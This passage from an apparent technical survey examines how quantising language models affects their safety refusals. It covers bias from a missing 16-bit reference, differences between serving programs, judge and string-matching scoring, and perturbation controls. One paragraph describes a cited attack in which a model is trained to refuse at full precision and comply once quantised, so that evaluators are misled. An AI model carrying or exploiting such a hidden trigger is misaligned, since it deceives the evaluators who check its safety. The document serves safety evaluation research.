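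The change in a model's uncertainty about its first token did not separate hidden-danger versions from the rest (p = 0.61). This direct test isn't decisive, because a model can become as certain of "Sure" as it used to be of "I". There is better evidence that openings change. Versions that lost more refusals also opened their remaining refusals in more varied ways (a correlation of −0.78 between refusals and the variety of openings). After GPTQ, the most common opening in Llama 3.2 1B's refusals became 34 percentage points less common, and the refusals grew by 68 tokens on average. But string matching misses some reworded refusals, so part of the correlation comes from the measurement.

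Kadadekar combined four such changes in wording into a screening score. It flagged all ten dangerous rows for proper safety tests and passed 23 of the 45 versions as low-risk. But Kadadekar fitted the score on the same rows and says it needs recalibrating before use elsewhere. The score also compares the quantised model's refusals with the reference's, so an evaluator who can't run the reference can't compute it.

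Von Rad and colleagues suggest that capability looks so well preserved after compression because methods are selected on the benchmarks used to measure it. Designers usually test compression methods on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, and the methods that do well there become popular. Abilities that designers check less often, such as multi-step reasoning, are less protected, and refusals are presumably less protected still. This would make MMLU, the score most likely to be available for a model whose reference cannot be run, a particularly poor guide to the rest of that model's behaviour.

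All these explanations concern accidental damage, but someone can also train a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantised.

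## How an unmeasured gap biases the estimated loss of safety

Kadadekar cites a 2024 demonstration of such an attack by Egashira and colleagues. Suppose an attacked model refuses 95% of harmful requests at 16 bits but only 20% at both 8 and 4 bits. An evaluator who can't run the 16-bit version uses the 8-bit one as the reference, finds that the 4-bit version refuses just as often, and concludes that quantisation to 4 bits did not reduce safety. The evaluator misses the 75-percentage-point drop in refusals between 16 and 8 bits.

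Accidental gaps are presumably much smaller, but they distort the result in the same way.

### The size and direction of the error

Let H be the safety score of the missing higher-precision reference, R the score of the stand-in reference that the evaluator runs in its place, and Q the score of the quantised model under test. Then

Q − H = (Q − R) + (R − H)

or, in words,

true change = measured change + unmeasured gap

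This always holds, because R cancels out. An evaluator who reports the measured change as if it were the true one is wrong by exactly the size of the gap. In these invented examples the scores are refusal rates in percent:

| H | R | Q | Measured change | Unmeasured gap | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 86 | 80 | −6 | −4 | −10 |
| 90 | 93 | 80 | −13 | +3 | −10 |
| 90 | 70 | 80 | +10 | −20 | −10 |
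| 95 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −75 | −75 |

The evaluator understates the loss if the stand-in is less safe than the missing reference, and overstates it if the stand-in is safer. In the third example, the stand-in is so much less safe than the reference that a real loss looks like an improvement. All the signs reverse for attack success rate, and also in studies such as *Silent Alarm* that subtract the quantised score from the reference score.

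The tested model may not have been made from the stand-in. A 4-bit AWQ file, for example, is normally made directly from the 16-bit weights, not from an 8-bit version of the model. The formula still works with an 8-bit stand-in, but the measured change is then not the effect of any actual conversion.

Banterhearts' results for Llama 3.2 3B show how much the choice of stand-in can matter. The FP16 version did run, so we can pretend it was missing and calculate the GPTQ copy's loss of safety against each of the other versions instead. The GPTQ copy refused 122 of 220 harmful requests, as counted by string matching.

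| Reference | Requests refused | Gap from FP16 (points) | Measured change for GPTQ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 168 | – | −20.9 |
| Q8_0 | 164 | −1.8 | −19.1 |
| Q6_K | 170 | +0.9 | −21.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 169 | +0.5 | −21.4 |
| Q4_K_M | 146 | −10.0 | −10.9 |
| Q3_K_S | 209 | +18.6 | −39.5 |

Any of the three highest-precision stand-ins would have given nearly the correct estimate of the loss. Q4_K_M would have halved the estimate, and Q3_K_S would have nearly doubled it, though it would be an odd reference for a 4-bit model. By the judge's labels, however, all six versions in the table refused 100% of the requests, so the gap is zero for every stand-in and the GPTQ copy's estimated loss is 21.8 points whichever one the evaluator uses. The gap therefore depends on how the evaluator scores the answers as well as on which two versions are compared.

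Relative losses are more sensitive to the gap, because R replaces H in the denominator too. Meditron-7B's fall from 10.2% to 7.3% was a relative loss of 28%. If the 10.2% had come from a stand-in and the missing reference had refused 12.2%, the relative loss would have been 40%. The same 2-point gap would change the relative loss far less for a model that refuses 90%.

The formula does not apply to item flips, the requests on which two models disagree, but their number can be bounded. If the tested model and the stand-in disagree on 20 requests, and the stand-in and the missing reference disagree on 12, then the tested model and the missing reference disagree on between 8 and 32. The 12 cannot be inferred from a gap of zero between refusal rates, because two models can refuse equally often but refuse different requests.

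### Two 7B models measured from Q8_0

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142*, published in April 2026, had no FP16 variant of Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5-7B, so it measured degradation in both models against a Q8_0 baseline. The report lists as a limitation that this baseline "introduces a systematic underestimation" of the total degradation from FP16.

Kadadekar ran both models at FP16, on a rented 48 GB graphics card that cost $0.77 an hour, but only to record their internal activations. Generating all 48,603 safety answers in the study took about 35 GPU-hours, or roughly 40 minutes for each version of a model. At that speed, generating the missing FP16 answers for both models would have cost about a dollar, and at a fifth of that speed, about five dollars. Those answers would have come from different software than the Q8_0 ones, which creates a problem of its own, but they would have given some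 idea of the gap.

The claim of systematic underestimation is true only if Q8_0 consistently refuses less than FP16. For the four smaller models, Banterhearts ran both:

| Model | FP16, string matching | Q8_0, string matching | Gap, string matching | Gap, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.6% | 94.5% | +0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.4% | 74.5% | −1.82 | 0.00 |
| Phi-2 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 0.00 | +2.60 |
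| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1% | 83.2% | −0.91 | +1.36 |

Only two of the eight gaps are negative. The average gap is −0.45 points by string matching but +0.99 by the judge, so even its direction depends on the method. By the judge's labels, Q8_0 is if anything the safer version, and using it as the reference would overstate the 7B models' loss of safety.

The gaps are also small in absolute terms. String matching finds 2 more refusals, 4 fewer, no change and 2 fewer, out of 220. The largest gap, from the judge's labels for Phi-2, fits a change from 154 refusals out of 220 to 159 out of 219, with one answer apparently missing its label. Even if the four lost refusals of Llama 3.2 3B were the only answers that changed, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. Banterhearts also warns that Ollama may give slightly different answers on repeat runs of the same test,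 even at settings meant to prevent this. The data fit a gap of zero at least as well as a small loss.

"Unknown bias, probably small" would have been a better description than Banterhearts' "systematic underestimation". That description was probably based on the damage to the weights, since Q8_0 has already lost some information and a comparison that starts there leaves this out. But refusals do not fall steadily as the rounding gets coarser. From Q8_0 to Q6_K, the next step down, the refusal rate by string matching rose for four of the six models, including both 7B ones.

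### Which 7B results the gap could change

The smaller models' gaps, measured by string matching, range from −1.82 to +0.91 points. Adding these to the measured changes of the 7B models shows what the changes from FP16 would be if the 7B models had gaps in the same range. The last column uses +2.60, the largest gap measured with the judge. Mixing the two scoring methods is not strictly valid, but it gives an idea of the effect of a slightly larger gap.

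| Version | Measured from Q8_0 | From FP16, string-matching range | From FP16, gap of +2.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q3_K_S | −8.64 | −10.46 to −7.73 | −6.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | −12.27 | −14.09 to −11.36 | −9.67 |
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K | −11.36 | −13.18 to −10.45 | −8.76 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −12.27 | −14.09 to −11.36 | −9.67 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −15.91 | −17.73 to −15.00 | −13.31 |

Kadadekar counts a version with stable quality as a hidden danger if its refusal rate falls by 10 points. Qwen2.5-7B at Q3_K_S lost 19 refusals, and 22 would have put it past that threshold. If FP16 refused three more requests than Q8_0, this version would become the tenth hidden danger, since its BERTScore barely changed. Mistral's GPTQ copy stays past the threshold for any gap in the string-matching range, but not if the gap is as large as +2.60.

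Kadadekar names Mistral's GPTQ copy as the only version close to the threshold, with a margin of 2.27 points. But Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K has the same margin, and Mistral at Q2_K has only 1.36. All three are 7B versions measured from Q8_0, so nobody measured the gap for the classifications that a small gap could overturn. Apart from Mistral's AWQ copy, the other six dangerous versions come from small models with an FP16 reference. The study's main finding, that good quality scores can hide a large loss of refusals, does not depend on the gap.

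The string-matching range may be too narrow for Mistral. String matching misses most of Mistral's refusals, so a slight change of phrasing can move the score a lot. From Q8_0 to Q6_K, the score rose by 5.00 points by string matching but only 1.14 by the judge. Rounding to 8 bits disturbs the weights much less than rounding to 6, so the gap between FP16 and Q8_0 is probably smaller than 5 points. But if it were +5, Mistral's GPTQ copy would have lost only 7.3 points.

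For Qwen at Q3_K_S, the scoring method matters far more than the gap. The two scoring methods differ by nearly 9 points, about five times the largest string-matching gap in the smaller models. When scored by the judge, this version's refusal rate was 0.23 points higher than that of Q8_0.

### The gap compared with sampling error

A refusal rate from a limited set of prompts is only an estimate. Each version in the Banterhearts study answered 220 harmful requests, 100 from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks, and the published percentages all fit that number. For Qwen2.5-7B at Q3_K_S, the standard error of the difference is

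√(0.932 × 0.068 ÷ 220 + 0.845 × 0.155 ÷ 220) ≈ 3.0 points

if the two sets of answers are independent samples. The 95% interval for the measured change then runs from about −14.5 to −2.8. The answers are not really independent, because both versions saw the same requests. Pairing the answers request by request could narrow the margin from ±5.8 points to ±3.7 at best, if all 19 changes were losses. Either way, sampling error is at least twice as large as the largest string-matching gap.

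Banterhearts gives the smallest difference in refusals that the study could reliably detect as 18.3 points. This looks too pessimistic for 220 prompts. With the usual settings (80% power and a 5% significance level) and a refusal rate of 50%, which is the worst case, the formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 220) ≈ 13.3 points

A threshold of 18.3 points would be consistent with about 117 prompts. With 220 prompts and a refusal rate of 90%, the smallest detectable difference is about 8 points. On any of these figures, a gap of 2 points is far too small for the study to detect, so it cannot distinguish whether Qwen at Q3_K_S lost 8.6 points or 10.5.

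The gap can't be ignored, because it doesn't shrink as the evaluator adds prompts, as sampling error does. In the Qwen example, using about 2,250 prompts would reduce the margin of error from ±5.8 points to ±1.8. Beyond that, a gap of 1.8 points would be the larger source of error, and more prompts would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### Other results that depend on the reference

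The stand-in's own change is always zero because it is compared with itself. Banterhearts' results therefore list Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B at Q8_0 with a change of 0.00 in quality and refusals. A reader could easily take those zeros as evidence that 8-bit quantisation is harmless. Banterhearts' quick guide to choosing formats also puts FP16 and Q8_0 on the same line, with the advice "Deploy (baseline safe)". Nobody has tested whether Q8_0 is as safe as FP16 for the two 7B models.

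This also leaves only four models in the summary for Q8_0, while the summaries for the lower GGUF levels cover six, so the levels are not directly comparable. Q6_K appears slightly safer than Q8_0 only because its summary includes the two 7B models. By string matching, the average change in refusals is −0.45 points at Q8_0 and +0.61 at Q6_K, but the Q6_K average is −0.46 for the four models that have both levels and an FP16 reference.

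All the changes for one model share the same error. Three of Mistral's versions count as dangerous or nearly so, but these results are not independent, because all three depend on the 52 refusals that string matching counted for Q8_0. If FP16 had refused 46 requests, the losses at Q2_K and under GPTQ would both drop below 10 points, and only the AWQ version would still be in that group.

Comparing two quantised versions of the same model does not require the reference. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94.5% of requests at Q4_K_M and 84.5% at Q3_K_S, a 10-point difference that does not depend on the FP16 score. An evaluator who only has to choose between those two versions can ignore the unmeasured gap.

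Correlations within one model also stay the same, because subtracting a constant from every score shifts all the points equally. The signs of Kadadekar's correlations therefore don't depend on the missing FP16 scores, although the 7B models have one point fewer because Q8_0 is their reference rather than one of the versions compared. Correlations across several models are less secure, because each model has its own gap and its points would shift by a different amount.

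An unmeasured gap can greatly change a ratio. Banterhearts divides the change in refusals by the change in BERTScore to see which moves faster. Mistral at Q6_K has the most extreme ratio, 262, because its refusal rate rose by 5.00 points while its BERTScore fell by 0.02. Both measures have an unmeasured gap. If Mistral's gaps matched Llama 3.2 3B's (−1.82 for refusals and −0.18 for BERTScore), the ratio would be about 16.

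The gap in quality can also change a version's category. Mistral at Q2_K counts as a near-hidden danger because its BERTScore fell by 2.12 points, over Kadadekar's limit of 2. A BERTScore gap of +0.15, like Qwen2.5-1.5B's, would reduce the fall to 1.97 and make this version a full hidden danger, provided the loss of refusals stayed above 10 points.

### Gaps measured in other tests

Refusal rates measure only one part of safety. Banterhearts also publishes FP16 and Q8_0 scores for bias and truthfulness, and two studies from the previous section compared 16-bit models with other 8-bit formats. In this table, a positive change means the 8-bit version was safer.

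| Test | Models | 8-bit format | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, string matching | Four small models | Q8_0 | −1.8 to +0.9 |
| Refusals, judge | Four small models | Q8_0 | 0.0 to +2.6 |
| BBQ, answers without a stereotype | Four small models | Q8_0 | −0.5 to +4.0 |
| TruthfulQA, correct answers | Four small models | Q8_0 | −6 to +6 |
| SORRY-Bench (Agnihotri and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 8-bit | about +1 |
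| DeceptionBench (Agnihotri and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 8-bit | −4.3 |
| Jailbreak resistance (von Rad and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | SmoothQuant | −7.5 |

Most of these changes are probably noise. The TruthfulQA scores rest on 50 questions per version, and Banterhearts advises ignoring them for deployment decisions. The largest BBQ change, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, is 8 answers out of 198. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall in jailbreak resistance, which was measured on 1,300 prompts, although the classifier that labelled the answers was unreliable. SmoothQuant also rounds the activations, which Q8_0 does not. Two 8-bit formats can therefore have quite different gaps, and the small ones measured for Q8_0 are weak evidence about an FP8 or INT8 stand-in that rounds activations too.

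Almost no research covers the earlier step, from 32 bits to 16. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) found that an internal measure of whether small models recognise harmful prompts changed no more between 32 and 16 bits than between random seeds, but changed more under 4-bit quantisation. This gives some reassurance to evaluators who treat a published 16-bit model as the original, although the measure is not a refusal rate.

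### Why large models may have different gaps

The four models with measured gaps have between 1.2 and 3.2 billion parameters, and there are several reasons to doubt that their gaps carry over to models with hundreds of billions.

The main one is that the stand-in for a very large model will often be worse than Q8_0. For a trillion-parameter model on a single 640 GB server it would be Q4_K_M, so the unmeasured gap would run from 16 bits all the way down to 4. Among the four small models, that gap is already much larger by string matching:

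| Model | Gap from FP16 to Q4_K_M, string matching | Gap, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.18 | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −10.00 | 0.00 |
| Phi-2 | −3.64 | +2.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.09 | −1.36 |

With Q4_K_M as the reference, an evaluator who used string matching would have understated the loss of safety for all four models, so "systematic underestimation" would be a fair description for that scoring method. With the judge's scores, the gaps are still small and go in both directions.

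Model size itself could widen or narrow the gap. Banterhearts suggests that models of 13 billion parameters or more may behave differently because their weights are more redundant, which would make the gap smaller. But in *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers and colleagues found the opposite pattern for capability when they rounded activations as well as weights. Ordinary 8-bit methods worked on smaller models but failed from about 6.7 billion parameters, when extreme activation values became widespread. Measuring only the smaller models would have made the gap look negligible. Q8_0 does not round activations, so it should avoid that failure, but the example shows that a gap can appear quite suddenly as models get larger.

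Many of the largest models are also mixture-of-experts models, in which a small rounding error could send a token to a different expert. None of the four small models has this design. Answer length may matter too. Banterhearts stopped each answer after 256 tokens, while a reasoning model can write thousands, which leaves more room for two versions to diverge before they refuse or comply.

Even for a model of similar size and design, the range of four measured gaps is a weak guide. If a fifth model's gap came from the same distribution as the other four, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the five. It would therefore have a two in five chance of being the highest or lowest, and so falling outside the range of the first four. An evaluator who wants a cautious range should make it wider than the range in the table of small models.

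### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who is willing to assume limits for the gap can turn them into limits for the true change. If the gap lies between a lower value *a* and an upper value *b*, then

measured change + a ≤ true change ≤ measured change + b

A refusal rate must be between 0% and 100%, so some limits on the true loss need no assumption. The loss is at most 100 − Q, which would occur if the missing reference had refused every request. The table applies this to two of the 7B versions, using string matching to identify refusals and ignoring sampling error.

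| Assumed gap | Qwen2.5-7B at Q3_K_S | Mistral 7B under GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −8.6 | −12.3 |
| Between −2 and +2 | −10.6 to −6.6 | −14.3 to −10.3 |
| Between −5 and +5 | −13.6 to −3.6 | −17.3 to −7.3 |
| Between −10 and +10 | −15.5 to +1.4 | −22.3 to −2.3 |
| No assumption | −15.5 to +84.5 | −88.6 to +11.4 |

If the gap is up to 5 points either way, both versions still lost refusals, but it is unclear whether either lost 10 points. If the gap is up to 10 points, Qwen may not have lost any refusals.

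The limit at 100% is most useful for models that refuse nearly everything. Qwen2.5-7B refused 84.5% of requests at Q3_K_S, so its loss cannot be more than 15.5 points, whatever the original's refusal rate. Mistral's GPTQ copy refused only 11.4% by string matching, so the same limit allows a loss of up to 88.6 points, which is too loose to be useful. By the judge's labels, Qwen refused 99.8% of requests at Q8_0, so its refusal rate at FP16 can be at most 0.2 points higher. By this measure, using Q8_0 as the reference cannot have understated any of Qwen's losses by more than 0.2 points on these 220 requests, although it could have overstated them.

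It is often easier to calculate how large a gap would change the conclusion. For Qwen at Q3_K_S to cross the 10-point line, FP16 would have to refuse at least 1.36 points more than Q8_0. Llama 3.2 3B had a larger gap than that, so the evaluator should not rely on Qwen's classification. For Mistral's AWQ copy to drop below the line, FP16 would have to refuse about 6 points less than Q8_0. None of the four small models had a gap close to that size, so the gap is unlikely to change Mistral's classification, though sampling error still could.

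Sampling error widens the bounds further. A simple and cautious method is to add the limits of the gap to the ends of the sampling interval. For Qwen at Q3_K_S, a gap of up to 2 points either way widens the interval from −14.5 to −2.8 into one from −16.5 to −0.8. With a gap of up to 5 points, the upper end rises to +2.2, and the evaluator can no longer rule out that the model lost no safety.

The gap causes the most trouble when an evaluator wants to show that quantisation made no important difference. The evaluator has to set an equivalence margin, the largest change that counts as unimportant, and the whole interval for the true change has to fit inside it. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the gap may be up to 2.6 points either way. The interval for the measured change must then fit within ±0.4 points. If the evaluator treats answers from the tested version and the stand-in as independent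 samples, this would take roughly 30,000 prompts for a model that refuses about 93% of requests, even if both had the same refusal rate. If the gap could be up to 3 points, no number of prompts would be enough.

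## Whether a measured difference is due to quantisation

Subtracting a reference's score from a quantised model's score measures the effect of quantisation only if the two tests are otherwise identical. A substitute reference often introduces other differences, because the evaluator uses whatever version and program will run. Comparisons with a true 16-bit reference can also have this problem, and the ones that show some of the largest safety losses in the Banterhearts data do have it.

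### When the two versions run in different programs

Banterhearts ran the GGUF models, including the FP16 references, in Ollama, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. Each AWQ or GPTQ loss was therefore measured with both the weights and the program changed. Banterhearts lists this as a limitation, but Kadadekar's list of limitations omits it.

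Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) shows how much the program used to run a model can affect safety results. It compares three of the same models in Ollama with their FP16 versions in vLLM and TGI, two programs for serving models to many users. Llama 3.2 1B refused 98.3% of jailbreak prompts at Q8_0 in Ollama but only 50.0% at FP16 in either of the others. Loss of precision can't explain the lower refusal rate, because the FP16 version is more precise. Across all the safety tests, vLLM and TGI led to the same verdict on 95.7% of answers, while Ollama and vLLM did so on only about 72%.

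These tests used the same 220 harmful requests as the AWQ and GPTQ tests, so we can recalculate those losses with vLLM's FP16 version as the reference. In vLLM, Llama 3.2 1B refused 114 requests (54 from AdvBench and 60 jailbreaks), compared with 206 in Ollama. The GPTQ copy refused 56, so its loss falls from 150 refusals to 58.

| Version | Change from FP16 in Ollama (points) | Change from FP16 in vLLM (points) |
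|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | −61.8 | −20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | −68.2 | −26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −22.7 | −9.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | −20.9 | −7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AWQ | −24.5 | −16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ | −47.7 | −39.5 |

The average loss falls from 41 points to 20, and both copies of Llama 3.2 3B drop below Kadadekar's 10-point threshold. This suggests that about half of the reported loss for these three models could come from the change of program. The calculation is rough, because vLLM and Transformers differ and string matching may work better on one program's answers than on another's.

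The other half may well be due to quantisation. All six copies still refused fewer requests than the vLLM reference, and the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 51 fewer than the AWQ copy, although both ran in Transformers. The losses at low GGUF levels can't be explained by a change of program, since those versions and their references all ran in Ollama. But Banterhearts' claim that AWQ and GPTQ are "categorically more dangerous" than GGUF is much weaker than it looked, because the format and the program changed together.

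It is now doubtful whether the result for Llama 3.2 3B holds, though it had seemed the best evidence that a model can lose refusals and keep its capability. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Ege Kaya tested the original model and its AWQ and GPTQ copies in a single program. The AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original (+1.0 point), and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. Both sets of results could be right, because Kaya's prompts and conversion software differed from those used for the earlier result.

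Kadadekar already loaded all six FP16 models in Hugging Face software to record their activations, so a better test would take little extra work. Generating the models' answers to the 220 requests there would give the AWQ and GPTQ copies a reference run in the same software.

Banterhearts concludes from the comparison of programs that the choice of program affects safety more than quantisation does, but that comparison included only two quantised levels, Q4_K_M and Q8_0. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 137*, which covers seven levels, attributes 57% of the total loss of safety to quantisation. Which factor has the larger effect probably depends on whether the comparison includes the very low levels.

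### Templates, settings and faulty files

Banterhearts suggests that the difference comes from the chat template, the text that a program wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. A GGUF file contains its own template, while vLLM and TGI use one from the model's Hugging Face files. Banterhearts did not test this by keeping the template fixed, but Kaya's results support it. Kaya sent identical token numbers to llama.cpp and to MLX, Apple's software for running models. At 16 bits, the results differed by 2.5 points for one model and 0.8 for another, and neither difference was significant.

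Some templates also add text that the evaluator did not write. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt. Llama's inserts the current date, so Kaya fixed the date to keep the runs comparable. An evaluator can catch such differences before generating answers by comparing the tokens that each program feeds to the model.

Decoding settings can also affect the measured difference. If a program picks each token at random according to its probability, the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. When Kaya ran the same 16-bit weights twice this way, the labels disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. Between a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run, the labels disagreed on 18.1% and 19.4%, only 3.0 and 0.5 percentage points more.

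Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness from sampling, but repeated runs can still differ. A server that processes several requests together may do the arithmetic in a different order, which slightly changes the probabilities. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* retested 55 cases in which processing requests together seemed to have changed the refusal label. The label changed again in 22 of them under standard vLLM, and in none under a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the other requests.

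Banterhearts' results also vary between runs. Llama 3.2 3B at Q4_K_M refused 146 of the 220 requests in the main data but 161 in the comparison of programs, both times in Ollama with no random sampling. The model refused 168 at FP16, so its refusal rate fell by 10.0 percentage points in the first run and 3.2 in the second. Something other than the precision must have changed, perhaps the version of Ollama.

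The quantised file may be faulty. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity about 11,000 times the original's, while the AWQ copy was fine. A safety test of that GPTQ file would have measured the effects of a failed conversion. Kaya's MXFP4 copy of the same model had a subtler fault. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, it added an invented message from the user. When Kaya expanded the weights to 16 bits and ran the model again, the fault still appeared in 8.5% of replies, so it came from the weights and not from the program's 4-bit arithmetic.

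Two files of the same size can also behave differently when neither is faulty. One of Kaya's MLX copies of Qwen2.5-3B and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M copy both use 5.00 bits per weight. In a test described below, the MLX copy gave harmful answers 4.1 percentage points more often than its original, and the Q4_K_M copy gave them 1.2 points less often, which is within sampling error. If different tools made the stand-in and the tested copy, part of the measured difference may come from the tools.

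A stand-in on a hosted service can bring all these unknowns at once. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of 13 providers and finds that none lets an outsider fully connect a published safety evaluation to the model that users get. Knowing the weights may not be enough either. *the name is not the model* describes a service in which a component of the software around the model decided the safety outcome, so checking the weights would not have revealed this. This is a single case and does not show how common the problem is.

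### When the scoring error changes with precision

String matching and the judge differ by more than 20 points on 23 of Banterhearts' 51 rows. For the GPTQ copy of Phi-2, the refusal rate is 3.2% by string matching and 41.9% by the judge. If the two methods differed by the same amount at every precision, they would still give the same loss in refusal rate, because subtraction would remove the difference. In the table, subtraction removes the difference for Mistral but not for the other two models.

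| Version | Judge minus string matching, reference (points) | Judge minus string matching, quantised (points) | Loss by string matching (points) | Loss by judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K | 67.7 | 70.6 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 11.4 | 38.7 | 55.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q2_K | 6.4 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 2.3 |

String matching misses most of Mistral's refusals at both precisions, so its estimate of the loss is close to the judge's. Llama 3.2 1B mostly uses the expected phrases at FP16 but apparently not at Q2_K, so string matching shows a collapse in refusals where the judge shows almost no change. An evaluator who checks the classifier only on the reference would miss this problem, so the check has to include answers from the quantised model.

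Judges' mistakes also affect the result. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which version had written them. The judge found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, but the estimate from the hand labels, weighted to represent all the prompts, was 38.3%. Much of the disagreement came from cutting replies off after 128 tokens. Many replies began with a warning, started to comply and then broke off, and Kaya counted these as harmful more often than the judge did.

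The estimated rise in harmful replies from 4-bit quantisation of this model depended heavily on whose labels were used. It was 6.2 points with the judge's labels, 11.0 with those of a second judge, Llama Guard, and 19.4 with Kaya's (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). All three estimates are positive, so the evidence that harmful replies increased is much stronger than the evidence on the size of the increase.

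String matching counts incoherent text as compliance unless it happens to contain a refusal phrase, so a broken model looks dangerous. A judge may make the same mistake, as apparently happened with the incoherent 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. But a judge that checks only for harmful content counts incoherent text as safe, which makes the broken model look safer than the original. Kaya's judge had a separate label for incoherent replies. Evaluators should also report the share of these replies separately, rather than count them as harmful or safe.

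### Whether the change is more than chance

Even with the same program, template and scoring, a difference between two versions may be due to chance. Quantisation is also only one of many ways to disturb the weights, and another disturbance of the same size might change refusals just as much. In a November 2026 study, Kaya tested both possibilities on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya fixed the main tests in advance, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

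Kaya compared each 16-bit model with its 8-bit copy to see how much labels change when quantisation has almost no effect. The 8-bit copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but at most 35% of their replies matched the originals' word for word, and 3% to 10% of the labels changed. The share of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within sampling error. A different label on one request is therefore weak evidence that quantisation changed anything, but Kaya's main results are changes in the overall rate of harmful replies.

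Kaya used two tests. In the forced start, the model continues from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. In the free start, the model answers 400 jailbreak prompts without being given an opening.

| Change at 4 bits (points) | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Compliance, free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

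Only the differences of +6.2 and −10.3 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama complied with 45.0% of the jailbreaks at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so better recognition of harm cannot fully explain the drop in compliance.

The results for Qwen3-4B show why a second set of prompts is useful. On the 200 development prompts, its 4-bit copy complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the increase was only 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction. An evaluator who had used only the development prompts would have reported a substantial loss of safety.

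### Disturbing the weights by the same amount

Kaya's main experiment compares the real rounding error with artificial errors of the same size. If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding error, the quantised model is W + E. Kaya built "mirror" copies with the error reversed (W − E), copies with the same errors shuffled among neighbouring weights, and copies with random noise of equal size. The four weights from the first worked example show the idea:

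| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 0.42 | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.70 |
| 4-bit error, E | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Quantised, W + E | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Mirror, W − E | 0.44 | −0.14 | 0.02 | −0.70 |
| One possible shuffle | 0.46 | −0.17 | 0.04 | −0.73 |

All three altered versions are equally far from the original. Kaya also made copies with half and twice the real error, and ran each model on the test where its 4-bit copy's results had changed. The figures are percentage-point changes in harmful replies or compliance from the 16-bit model.

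| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit model | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffles | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three with random noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random copies average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, so disturbing the weights does not in itself push either model in one direction. Reversing the real rounding error reverses the estimated change, and a larger error produces a larger change. Kaya concludes that the effect on refusals depends on the specific rounding error and cannot be inferred from the number of bits or the loss of predictive accuracy.

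That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that rounding errors are worse for safety than random ones. Llama's six random and shuffled copies ranged from −7.3 to +6.5, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The real 4-bit copy is less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could be a fairly extreme draw from the same distribution. Reversing or doubling one of the random errors might produce the same orderly pattern. Qwen's real copy stands out more, at nearly three standard deviations, but six copies are too few to be sure. In both cases, two 4-bit copies of the same model can change in opposite directions, which would help explain why audits give conflicting results.

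Kaya also measured how strongly the models' activations pointed along the refusal direction, as Kadadekar had suggested. This signal was weaker in Qwen's 4-bit copy than in the original, as one would expect if the weakening explained the copy's extra harmful replies. But the signal fell nearly as much in the MXFP4 copy and in one of the random-noise copies, and neither was more compliant than the original. The measurement therefore can't replace a test of the model's answers.

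### Whether the controls work without the original

Kaya's controls require the original weights, because the rounding error is the difference between the restored weights and the originals. If the developer never published the originals, or never made any, nobody outside the developer can build the mirror or shuffled copies. If the originals exist but are too large to run, so are the controls, since Kaya stored them at 16 bits. An evaluator with enough main memory could run the controls slowly, but could also run the original model that way.

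The quantised file does give a rough idea of the error's size. If rounding errors are spread evenly between half a step below and half a step above zero, their typical size (the root mean square) is

step ÷ √12

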